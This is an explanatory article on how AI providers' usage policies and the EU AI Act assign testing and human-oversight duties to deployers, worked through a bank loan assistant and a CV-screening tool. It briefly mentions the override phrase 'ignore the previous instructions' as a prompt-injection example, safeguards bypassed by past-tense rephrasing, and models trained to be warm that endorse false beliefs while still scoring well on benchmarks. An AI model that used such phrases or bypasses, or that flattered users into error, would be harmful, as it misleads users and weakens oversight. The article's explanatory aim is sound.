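# Customer duties to test and oversee generative AI systems before and during use

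## What are customers asked to do, and why them?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, computer code or other material on request. A few companies develop the most capable models, and most organisations that want one buy access to it instead of building their own. They connect their software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The company that develops the model and offers it to others is the provider. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service is a deployer, and is also the provider's customer.

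Providers attach conditions and advice to this access. Much of it concerns abuse, such as fraud or spam, but some addresses ordinary error by asking customers to test what they build and to keep a person in charge where a wrong output could do serious harm. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) effective since 20 November 2026 prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as credit, without human review. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* advises that a qualified professional should review content before it reaches consumers where sensitive information or decisions are at stake. The company describes safety there as "a shared responsibility" and its committed partners as "a second line of defense", because its own safety features can fail. Legislators have begun to impose similar duties.

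### From the provider to the loan applicant

Suppose a bank buys access to a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and was not built for one specific use. The bank's software team writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to the bank's lending rules and applicants' uploaded documents, and puts it on the bank's website as a loan-enquiry assistant. The assistant answers questions about eligibility, summarises payslips and drafts letters for loan officers.

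OpenAI's *Business Terms* divide this chain in much the same way. The provider's services go into a "Customer Application", which the customer makes available to "End Users". But the person affected may not be an end user. An applicant who posts a paper form to the branch may receive a letter that the assistant drafted and never learn that the assistant exists.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
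|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data, internal test results, safety problems from development, traffic through the API | The model, its built-in safeguards, the customer's access |
| Application builder (here the bank's software team) | The instructions, the connected documents, how the whole assistant performs in tests | Instructions, documents, limits on inputs and outputs, the choice of model |
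| Deployer (here the bank's lending department) | Applicants' files, officers' workload, complaints, what became of each loan | Which tasks the assistant performs, who reviews its work, when to switch it off |
| Applicant | Their own circumstances and the answer they receive | The facts they supply, and whether they question the answer |

The bank has two of these roles itself. If it had bought a finished assistant from a software firm that sold the product under the firm's own name, that firm would be a downstream provider. A downstream provider is a customer of the model's developer and may have a provider's legal duties. The bank would then know less about the instructions and have less power to change them.

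Suppose the bank counts income from a fixed-term contract once the applicant has been in the job for twelve months. An applicant who has been in hers for fourteen months asks whether her income counts, and the assistant fluently replies that it does not. No test at the provider could have exposed this mistake, because the right answer exists only in the bank's rulebook. An engineer at the provider who read the exchange would probably notice nothing odd. The best reason for giving the duty to customers is that the bank has the rule, the record of the conversation and the means to correct the assistant. OpenAI (2020) made a similar point about bias when it launched its API, locating the problem "at the intersection of a system and a deployed context".

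Customers also lack information about the models they use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal evaluations, but do not disclose much of it. The bank therefore has to test a component whose history it cannot fully inspect.

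### Why the provider cannot test every use

Providers test their models before release, but the results do not reliably predict what happens in use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Others measure the intended skill but miss the harm. In one experiment the report cites, researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. A bank that retrained a model to make it friendlier could introduce a similar fault without the published scores revealing it.

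It is also impossible to list every purpose for which customers will use a general-purpose model, let alone every phrasing. Researchers have bypassed models' safeguards just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. The problem is greater with AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and use other software. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions in advance. Testing many steps also costs substantially more than testing a single answer. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people must assess what an agent does while it runs.

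Providers are still responsible for testing the uses they can foresee, including loan enquiries, and customers may not be able to do what providers cannot. Mitchell and colleagues complain that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, while the tools they would need for it are virtually absent.

Testing is harder still because a model's outputs vary. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and, in ordinary use, picks among them with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Such plausible falsehoods, called "hallucinations", are hard to check because they look just like correct answers.

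Kalai and colleagues trace such falsehoods to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. They compare the production of true statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove a relation between the two:

rate of false outputs ≳ 2 × rate of errors in judging validity

The exact version subtracts two correction terms. The first is small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones, and the second is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for every right one, and no pattern in the data lets a model work out a birthday it has not learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers for at least a fifth of all the birthdays.

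Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore one that abstains. Developers who train models to score well on these tests therefore reward guessing.

The bank can reduce the risk by having its assistant look up the lending rules for each question, but it cannot eliminate the risk this way because the analysis by Kalai and colleagues also covers models that search and retrieve documents. Models have improved since their May 2025 experiment, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current techniques could not lower failure rates enough for many high-stakes settings.

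### Testing, oversight and automation bias

Pre-deployment testing requires the customer to check the complete application against its intended use before real people depend on it. The bank might give its assistant 500 past enquiries with known answers and compare the replies with those answers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends testing with both representative inputs and inputs from someone trying to break the product. Attempts to break it would include prompt injection, in which a user types something like "ignore the previous instructions" to turn the assistant away from its task.

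Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe three positions a person can have in relation to the system.

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect: a loan officer reads every refusal letter before it goes out.
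- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in: the assistant answers questions on the website, and an employee watches the conversations and takes over when one goes wrong.
- With a human over the loop, a person sets the goals and reviews totals: a manager decides which enquiries the assistant may handle and studies the month's refusals and complaints.

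Darapaneni and colleagues describe a typical weakness in each of the three forms of oversight. People who approve individual decisions start to rubber-stamp them when the volume is high. People who monitor the system become less vigilant over time, and those who review only totals learn late about harm to an individual. Darapaneni and colleagues advise combining the three according to the stakes and reserving individual approval for cases such as loans above a set value.

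Comparing decisions across many cases can nevertheless reveal patterns that case-by-case approval misses. The same book describes a hypothetical loan-servicing agent that sends about 300 proposals a day to a human reviewer. The agent has no record of borrowers' sex but infers it from their names. In a simulated log of 6,000 accounts, it proposed adverse action, such as a freeze or a referral to debt collectors, more often for accounts it took to be women's, by an average of 6 percentage points at equal risk. This bias was deliberately built into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence about real lenders, but it does show that a comparison across the whole log can detect a bias of this size, which a person reading one proposal at a time would be very unlikely to notice.

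Some researchers distinguish the first two positions more sharply. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which a person in the loop is part of the process that generates the output, since nothing comes out without them, whereas a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. Under this taxonomy, only the person on the loop is strictly doing oversight. Providers' guidance and much of the literature also count approval as oversight. The distinction is still useful to the bank because an officer who must click to release each letter may have become part of the process that produces the letters, rather than someone who oversees it.

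What the reviewer sees also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. For example, a loan officer who approves "send the applicant an eligibility letter" has not checked the income figure in the letter. OpenAI advises that reviewers have whatever they need to verify an output, such as the original notes behind a summary.

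People who have the evidence in front of them may still miss an error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led them to reject it. For example, an officer with a payslip for £3,200 on the desk might read £2,300 in the assistant's summary and sign a refusal based on the wrong figure.

### How checking passed to the customer

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it required every proposed application to pass what it called a "mandatory production review process" before going live. Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI said it sold access instead of publishing the model partly because it could not easily predict what people would do with it, and an API let it widen or withdraw access as it learned. It also expected developers to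 have people monitoring for adverse behaviour, so customers had oversight duties from the beginning.

That pre-launch check applied even to small projects. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a book on building with GPT-3, then OpenAI's model, an application counted as live once more than five people used it, colleagues included, and a developer who launched without approval risked losing access. But the check was light. On its request form, OpenAI asked for a description of the application and its safeguards, and a video of up to two minutes per feature showing several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. It typically replied within two business days. A reviewer could reject a bad idea on this evidence but could hardly estimate how often the finished product would be wrong.

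OpenAI then dismantled the procedure in stages. In November 2021 it abolished the waiting list for developers but still reviewed applications before launch, as OpenAI (2021) announced. According to the changelog in its usage policies, OpenAI reorganised the procedure into "App Review" in March 2022, let developers launch without waiting for a decision from 25 October 2022, and stopped requiring them to register applications from 9 November 2022. Automated and manual monitoring for violations replaced registration. The change became more widely known on 1 March 2023, when chief executive Sam Altman wrote, in a post that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced, that the company had removed its pre-launch review.

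In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson explained why developers would no longer have to queue for approval of an "app idea in concept". OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps", and its monitoring had improved significantly, so it would now watch traffic and investigate problems as they appeared. TechCrunch added a commercial motive, since automation let the company admit more applications while it was under pressure to make a profit.

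Experience gave the change some support. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that real misuse often differed from what staff had feared. They had expected political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products. The limits they had set on output length as a precaution had little effect on policy violations. If a provider cannot predict how its system will be misused, it makes sense to monitor traffic for misuse.

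Monitoring could replace the old review as a defence against abusive customers, because spam is recognisable in the traffic. It gave little protection against a well-meaning customer's faulty product, because a wrong answer about fixed-term contracts looks like a right one, so customers had to find those faults themselves. OpenAI has since restored prior approval for a few cases. Its November 2026 policies require this approval for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models, and for national security and law enforcement uses. An application that merely uses a model to power its features does not need it, so the bank may launch its assistant without asking OpenAI.

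The bank then faces three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what it must do, which depends on its contract with the provider and on the law on lending and AI. The second is whether those measures work, which depends on how many of the assistant's errors the tests expose before launch and how many the loan officers catch afterwards. The third is who answers to the applicant when the tests and the loan officers both fail to prevent a wrong refusal. A bank could satisfy every clause of its contract with a review that catches almost no errors, and the applicant would still want to know whom to hold responsible.

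## What do AI providers' contracts require?

The bank signs a general agreement with its provider about price, data and liability, which also binds it to a separate usage policy that the provider revises from time to time. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, for example, barred customers from violating OpenAI's policies or letting end users violate them. A bank that skips a review required under the policy has therefore broken its contract, even if the review would have found nothing wrong.

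The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft differ considerably in wording. OpenAI's took effect on 20 November 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, sets its conditions in an *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*. Version 2.0 dates from 1 April 2025, but Microsoft holds customers to the most current version, so a business relying on that text should check for a newer one.

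### Which uses trigger the duty

Microsoft's requirement is the broadest. Customers must ensure that all applications they build with its AI services are "tested thoroughly, continuously" and subject to "appropriate human oversight". A stricter rule applies, in any industry, to applications that may seriously affect someone's legal or financial position, life or job opportunities, or human rights, or that may cause physical or psychological harm. Microsoft prohibits decisions or actions without appropriate human oversight in these applications.

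OpenAI's ban on automating high-stakes actions without human review depends on both the effect and the area. It covers any action that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. The policy names twelve areas, including credit, employment, housing, insurance, medicine and migration, but introduces them with "such as", so others may count too.

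In a copy of the policy printed in November 2025, OpenAI wrote "high-stakes decisions" where it now writes "actions". The current text also mentions transactions and submissions. The change matters most for AI agents. An agent that submits a mortgage application with the wrong income doesn't decide whether the mortgage is granted, but the applicant could still lose the house because of the mistake.

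Anthropic uses a closed list. Its requirements apply to anyone who uses its products to make a "High-risk AI Recommendation", which means a recommendation in one of eleven areas:

1. Legal: advice to an individual on their rights, liabilities or a specific legal matter, and documents for them to sign or file.
2. Medical: diagnosis, treatment, medication, and the interpretation of a person's symptoms or test results, including in mental health.
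3. Finance: personal recommendations about specific investments, and an individual's tax advice or tax return.
4. Credit: granting, refusing, pricing, cutting or closing a loan or credit line, and credit assessments used for those decisions.
5. Insurance: underwriting, pricing, claims, coverage and cancellation.
6. Housing: accepting, refusing or ranking applicants, and starting evictions or foreclosures.
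7. Employment: screening, ranking, hiring and promoting people, setting their pay or hours, and evaluating or dismissing them.
8. Education and credentials: admissions, grading of decisive exams, professional licences and findings of academic misconduct.
9. Healthcare access: priority in triage or on a waiting list, and eligibility for care.
10. Public benefits and services: eligibility, amounts, suspension and termination.
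11. Legal status and adjudication: the outcome of civil, administrative or arbitration cases, and immigration, asylum or citizenship status.

This list omits criminal justice because Anthropic bans the use of its products to make or suggest criminal justice decisions, such as whom to arrest or how long a sentence should be. OpenAI allows law enforcement uses it has approved, provided that people exercise judgement in high-stakes decisions and remain accountable for them.

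A precise list is easier to follow, but it can leave out relevant cases. When the bank's assistant wrongly tells an applicant that her fixed-term income does not count, she may never apply. It is doubtful whether that answer falls under Anthropic's credit heading, because the assistant has neither refused her a loan nor scored her creditworthiness. Microsoft's broader test covers it more easily, since the answer could affect her financial position.

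### Who must review, and when

Anthropic gives the fullest description of the reviewer. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. This human in the loop needs the training or experience to evaluate output in the field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the recommendation, so a clerk who may read a bank's refusal letters but not alter them would not qualify. The reviewer remains responsible for the recommendation's accuracy. The customer must also tell the affected person clearly that AI produced the recommendation.

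But Anthropic does not define "meaningfully". It sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per day, and it does not list the documents the reviewer must see.

OpenAI's wording is looser. Its policy requires "human review" of high-stakes actions but does not say who should do it or when, though the natural reading is that review comes before the action takes effect. *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which covers OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, prohibits automated decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement". In a statement that Amnesty International published in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its long-standing rule as one of "appropriate human review". Involvement may be a weaker requirement than review, since a manager who chose the assistant's settings in January might count as involved in a refusal in June without having reviewed it.

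OpenAI is more specific about licensed work. A customer may offer others a tool that gives tailored advice that requires a licence to give only if a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". OpenAI does not specify whether the professional must read each answer or may instead approve the tool's design.

Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct requires customers to have some oversight of every application, but how much depends on what is appropriate. The earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required "meaningful human oversight" only "as appropriate for the application and circumstances". Microsoft does not specify any qualifications for the reviewer, and "oversight" can include monitoring as well as approval.

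Vague wording can be reasonable, because the same clause has to govern a hospital and a shoe shop. A rule requiring two minutes of review per case would be too little for the hospital and far too much for the shop. But a customer may not learn that it has misread a vague clause until the provider objects.

### Exclusions and favourable decisions

Anthropic's high-risk requirements exclude general information that does not apply the law, medicine or investment principles to someone's own circumstances. They also exclude wellness content, explanations of a decision that a qualified person has already given, business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual, and internal drafts and summaries that are not the final recommendation.

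The exclusion for summaries probably means that the high-risk requirements do not apply if the bank's assistant misreports the figure on a payslip and the error leads a loan officer to refuse the loan. The assistant only summarised a document, and the officer made the decision.

Another exclusion covers carrying out a decision a person has already made, or applying a fixed rule where the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". The bank's twelve-month rule is fixed, but the exclusion may not apply if the model has to work out from a messy employment contract when the job began, which could require judgement.

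Where the law permits, Anthropic also waives human review for four kinds of decision that are wholly favourable to the person concerned:

- paying an insurance claim;
- approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered;
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme;
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service.

A partial approval does not qualify for the exemption. An insurer's system may pay a £900 claim in full without review, but a qualified person must review an offer of £700 on the same claim. The exemption makes sense where review would only delay something the person wants and is entitled to. The exemption does not list credit, so a loan approval needs the same review as a refusal. Anthropic gives no reason, but it may be that a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it.

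OpenAI and Microsoft have no equivalent exemption. An insurer that moved its automatic payments from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's might therefore have to add a reviewer.

### Agents and physical equipment

Microsoft places additional duties on customers whose systems decide and act with little or no human intervention. They must give people adequate controls to monitor the system, detect anomalies and intervene, especially before sensitive or irreversible actions that may cause harm. They must also set up ways to warn of failures and repair them, and document what the system can do on its own, how it makes decisions and its limits. These duties describe a human on the loop, but the general code still applies, so an autonomous system may not make consequential decisions without appropriate oversight.

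OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require users of the company's agentic features to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This includes giving clear instructions, setting limits, and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. Users are responsible for what the agent does and buys on their behalf.

Anthropic has no separate review rule for software agents. It makes users responsible for their agents' compliance with the whole policy, so an agent that recommends refusing a loan needs the same qualified reviewer as any other application. It has written much more detailed rules for machinery. They apply when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and can do any of the following:

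- move through spaces where people may be present;
- apply enough force to injure someone;
- control hazardous energy or materials;
- act on the human body, for example by adjusting a drug dose;
- control safety systems such as fire suppression or emergency shutoffs;
- run an industrial process in which a fault could injure workers or the public.

A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller that works independently of the model, must enforce any limits on speed, force, temperature, dose and so on. For example, if a warehouse robot is limited to one metre per second in a shared aisle and the model sends a command for three, the controller must hold the robot to one.

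Anthropic exempts household devices that can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience, systems that only monitor equipment, enclosed laboratory instruments that handle non-hazardous materials, and plans that a qualified person reviews before a machine carries them out.

These rules protect people near a machine better than the rules on recommendations protect a loan applicant. The robot's speed stays limited even if its supervisor isn't watching, but the policy has no other safeguard if a loan officer misses a wrong refusal.

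### What the terms require in testing

Of the three usage policies, only Microsoft's code requires customers to test every application. The code's word "continuously" implies that they must keep testing after launch, but Microsoft does not say how many cases to try, what error rate is acceptable or who should judge the results. Another clause bars scenarios in which a system is likely to generate undesired content because of the model's limitations. Customers would probably have to test the system to know whether that clause applied.

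The May 2025 version of OpenAI's general agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating whether they are accurate and appropriate for the customer's purpose. It does not specify how to evaluate them, and it leaves out the phrase "including by utilizing human review as appropriate", which was in OpenAI's earlier business terms. The omission probably changed little for high-stakes uses, because the usage policy covers those separately. A further version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026).

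OpenAI's service terms require API customers to follow its developer documentation. If that includes the safety guide, which recommends trying to break an application before launch, ignoring the guide could be a breach. But the guide only recommends this testing, so skipping it may not be a breach, and the usage policy separately prohibits "unsolicited safety testing".

Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review all high-risk recommendations, but it does not require customers to test the application that makes them. For hardware, it says that users "should" assess what could go wrong, whom it could hurt and how much control they keep, considering risks such as prompt injection.

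| Policy | What triggers the duty | Who must review | Testing named | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, effective 20 November 2026 | Automating an action that materially affects a person, in areas such as credit or employment | A human; a licensed professional for tailored advice that requires a licence | None in the usage policy; the May 2025 agreement made customers responsible for evaluating outputs | What counts as review, and when it must happen |
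| Anthropic, effective 12 November 2026 | A recommendation in eleven areas, or six kinds of physical action | A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation; for machines, one able to stop them | None for recommendations; an assessment of possible outcomes for hardware | What makes a review "meaningful" |
| Microsoft, version of 1 April 2025 | Every application, with a stricter rule for consequential decisions and actions | No qualification given | "Thoroughly, continuously" | How much testing is enough, and what oversight is "appropriate" |

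### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic initially banned some uses that it now permits with review. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using its models for automated decisions about a person's eligibility for financial products, employment or housing. It allowed businesses to use the models when giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice, but only if a qualified professional reviewed the content first.

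Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, introduced the category of "high-risk use cases". The company explained that some decisions, such as those involving healthcare or legal guidance, have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then clarified that the high-risk requirements, in the version effective 15 September 2025, covered only consumer-facing outputs, not dealings between businesses. This limit is easy to defend when a law firm uses a model to prepare work for its own lawyers, who can judge the result. It is harder to defend when an employer uses a model to rank job applicants internally. The ranking is not obviously consumer-facing, because applicants never see it, but it may decide whether they get an interview.

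The November 2026 policy has no such limit. Its requirements now depend on what the recommendation is about, and it explicitly lists screening and ranking candidates. An employer whose internal tool probably fell outside the high-risk rules in 2025 now needs a qualified reviewer and has to tell candidates about the AI.

### One CV-screening tool under three policies

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs and builds a tool that scores each CV out of 100 against the job description and sorts the candidates. The three policies' requirements depend on how the retailer uses the results.

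If the tool emails rejections to the 1,500 lowest scorers without a person reviewing them, the retailer breaches all three policies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists include employment, and Microsoft's code mentions employment opportunities.

Now suppose the tool ranks the CVs but doesn't send rejections. A recruiter reads the top 500, fills the jobs and sends everyone else a standard rejection, although nobody has read the other 1,500 CVs. This looks like a breach of Anthropic's policy, because ranking is a high-risk recommendation and the retailer acted on the low rankings without reviewing them. Whether it breaches OpenAI's policy depends on whether ranking a candidate too low to be read is a step that materially affects their interests, which it probably is. Microsoft's requirement of "appropriate" oversight is more flexible. The retailer could argue that it meets this requirement if it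 regularly reads a random sample of low-scoring CVs and almost never finds a good candidate among them.

The safest arrangement is for the recruiter to see every proposed rejection beside the CV and be free to reverse it. At one minute each, 1,500 rejections would take 25 hours. If she reviews them all in one hour, she spends 2.4 seconds on each. The retailer could perhaps still call that "human review", as OpenAI requires, but it would struggle to call it meaningful. Anthropic's policy does not define when review is meaningful.

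Anthropic requires review of decisions to advance a candidate as well as decisions to reject one. Its exemption for favourable decisions does not cover jobs, where choosing one applicant usually means rejecting another.

The retailer might try to avoid the rule by having the tool summarise each CV without scoring it. Anthropic's exclusion for internal summaries would probably cover this, since the recruiter makes the judgement. But a summary that omits six years as a shop manager can lead to rejection just as a low score can. Or the retailer might apply a fixed rule and reject anyone without a driving licence. That works if candidates tick a box. But if the model has to infer from "I do the Saturday van deliveries" whether a candidate has a licence, the rejection depends on the model's judgement.

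The policies also differ on testing and disclosure. Microsoft would expect the retailer to test the tool before launch and keep testing it, perhaps by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the scores. Anthropic requires the retailer to tell candidates clearly that AI was used, and Microsoft requires disclosure so that nobody mistakes an AI-generated decision for a human one. OpenAI's usage policy has no such general disclosure rule, but OpenAI prohibits evaluating people on their "social behavior" or "personal traits". A retailer that asked the tool to estimate loyalty from a candidate's hobbies could breach that clause even if a recruiter read every CV.

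If the retailer buys the finished tool from a software firm, the firm is the provider's customer. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI held customers responsible for the activities of end users who use its services through the customer's application. The software firm could therefore be in breach if the retailer's recruiters stopped reading CVs, and it may have no way of knowing that they had. The firm can require recruiters to open each CV before rejecting it, and it can include the duty in its contract with the retailer. Anthropic's policy also applies directly to the end users of products that integrate its model, so the retailer would have duties of its own.

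### How providers monitor and enforce the terms

The main penalty is loss of access. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use, and the company may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end its access even if it only suspects a violation. Microsoft may withdraw a service from customers it deems to have violated the code, "at Microsoft's sole discretion". OpenAI also monitors for violations and lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

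OpenAI's older business terms allowed it to suspend a customer's access for "repeated or material violations" of its policies. Its May 2025 general agreement allowed suspension for any violation. OpenAI had to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer first, though it could act without notice where necessary. It also had to cooperate in restoring access once the customer had fixed the problem. Either side could terminate the agreement if the other committed a material breach and did not cure it within thirty days of written notice.

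Losing access could be serious for a retailer that depends on the tool for recruitment, but it would not help candidates who have already been rejected. None of the three policies sets out a remedy for them.

A provider has to find a breach before it can impose a penalty, and a missing human review is hard to detect from API traffic. The traffic contains the CV and the score, but it does not show whether a recruiter opened the CV afterwards, whether she was qualified or whether her manager allowed her to overrule the tool. Some breaches might leave traces, such as a standing instruction to reject every applicant who scores below 60 and email them at once. But careful and careless customers can send identical requests, because the review takes place in the customer's own software or at somebody's desk.

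To check compliance properly, a provider would need the customer's approval logs, the reviewers' qualifications and the test results. None of the three usage policies requires customers to submit these records routinely or schedules inspections. Reports from outside may help. Microsoft requires customers to give users a way to report problems, and asks customers to report suspected violations to Microsoft. However, a rejected job candidate may not be a user of the tool and may not know how long the recruiter spent on the application.

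The policies also give no enforcement figures, so readers cannot tell from them how often a provider has warned or cut off a customer for leaving out human review. A particular customer's terms may also differ from the published ones. OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions case by case, sometimes under separate written terms. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Someone refused a public benefit therefore might not be able to tell from the provider's policy what review the agency had agreed to carry out.

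## What does the law require of deployers?

Under its contract, the bank owes duties only to its provider. Legislation also lets regulators inspect and fine the bank, and some laws give the applicant rights. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its duties for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Data-protection law in the EU and the United Kingdom already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In the United States, the main federal rules bind government agencies, and the rules for private companies come mostly from state law.

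### How the EU AI Act divides oversight

The heaviest duties in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and essential services such as credit.

For all of these systems, the Act splits oversight between the company that designs the system and the organisation that uses it. The provider's duties are in Article 14. The text as of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system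 must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not require anyone to use these abilities at a given rate. A credit-scoring screen that clearly explains each score and has a working override button could satisfy much of the article even if no loan officer ever pressed the button.

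Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this double check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The deployer's duties are in Article 26, on the same Commission site. A deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. Article 26 does not define support, but enough time to read the file would be a natural part of it. The deployer must also:

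- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system's operation;
- suspend the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
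- tell employees and their representatives before using the system at work;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law is deemed to have met the monitoring duty.

Article 26 and Anthropic's usage policy both call for a competent reviewer with authority to change the result, but only Anthropic's policy requires that person to review every high-risk recommendation. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. If the provider's instructions call only for monitoring, it could be enough to have a "human on the loop", who watches the system and steps in when needed. The penalties for breaching Article 26 are heavier than losing access to a model, with fines for large companies of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

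### Who has to test

The AI Act places the duty to test before launch on the provider. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, using metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance to suit its purpose. Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Providers may also run trials in real-world conditions before launch, alone or with deployers.

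Deployers have no equivalent duty. If the bank buys a finished credit-scoring system, Article 26 does not require it to run 500 old applications through the system before switching it on. The bank's duties concern input data and monitoring, and monitoring starts when real applicants already depend on the result. The provider could fill this gap by including local tests in the instructions, which the deployer has to follow.

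A business that builds an application on a general-purpose model may be both a provider and a deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs, which can make it a provider under Article 25. A retailer that built its own CV-scoring tool would then have to test and document it, design it for oversight, and supervise its use. Many API customers build applications this way, so they cannot assume that the model's developer has done the testing the Act requires.

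The 2026 amendments slightly help customers who turn a system into a high-risk one. The original provider must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes and give the customer access for testing. But the provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not make its system high-risk, according to the amending text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

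### Impact assessments before first use

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's likely effect on people's rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses Annex III systems for creditworthiness checks or for life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. The bank would need an assessment for its credit-scoring system, but the retailer would not need one for its CV tool, even though that tool is also high-risk.

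The assessment must contain:

1. a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system;
2. the period and frequency of use;
3. the groups of people it is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups;
5. how the deployer will carry out human oversight;
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when the facts change. It may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, including one by the provider. None of the six items requires a measured error rate, so a bank could complete the assessment without running a test. A test would still help with the fourth item, because the risk of wrongly refusing people on fixed-term contracts is hard to describe without knowing how often this happens.

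Alessandro Mantelero sets out one method for rating the risks in a note for the Commission's research directorate. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed to it and how hard it is to remedy. Mantelero rejects numerical scores and averages across rights. This makes sense, because an average could mask serious discrimination if data security were good. The note is advice for researchers applying for EU funding, not official guidance on Article 27.

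Mantelero also warns against relying on the data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires for risky uses of personal data. He finds that, in practice, these assessments contain limited analysis of rights other than data protection. The 2026 amendments let deployers copy or cross-refer to the relevant parts of one. That saves work where the two assessments overlap, but a bank whose data protection assessment doesn't cover unequal treatment will still have to write that part.

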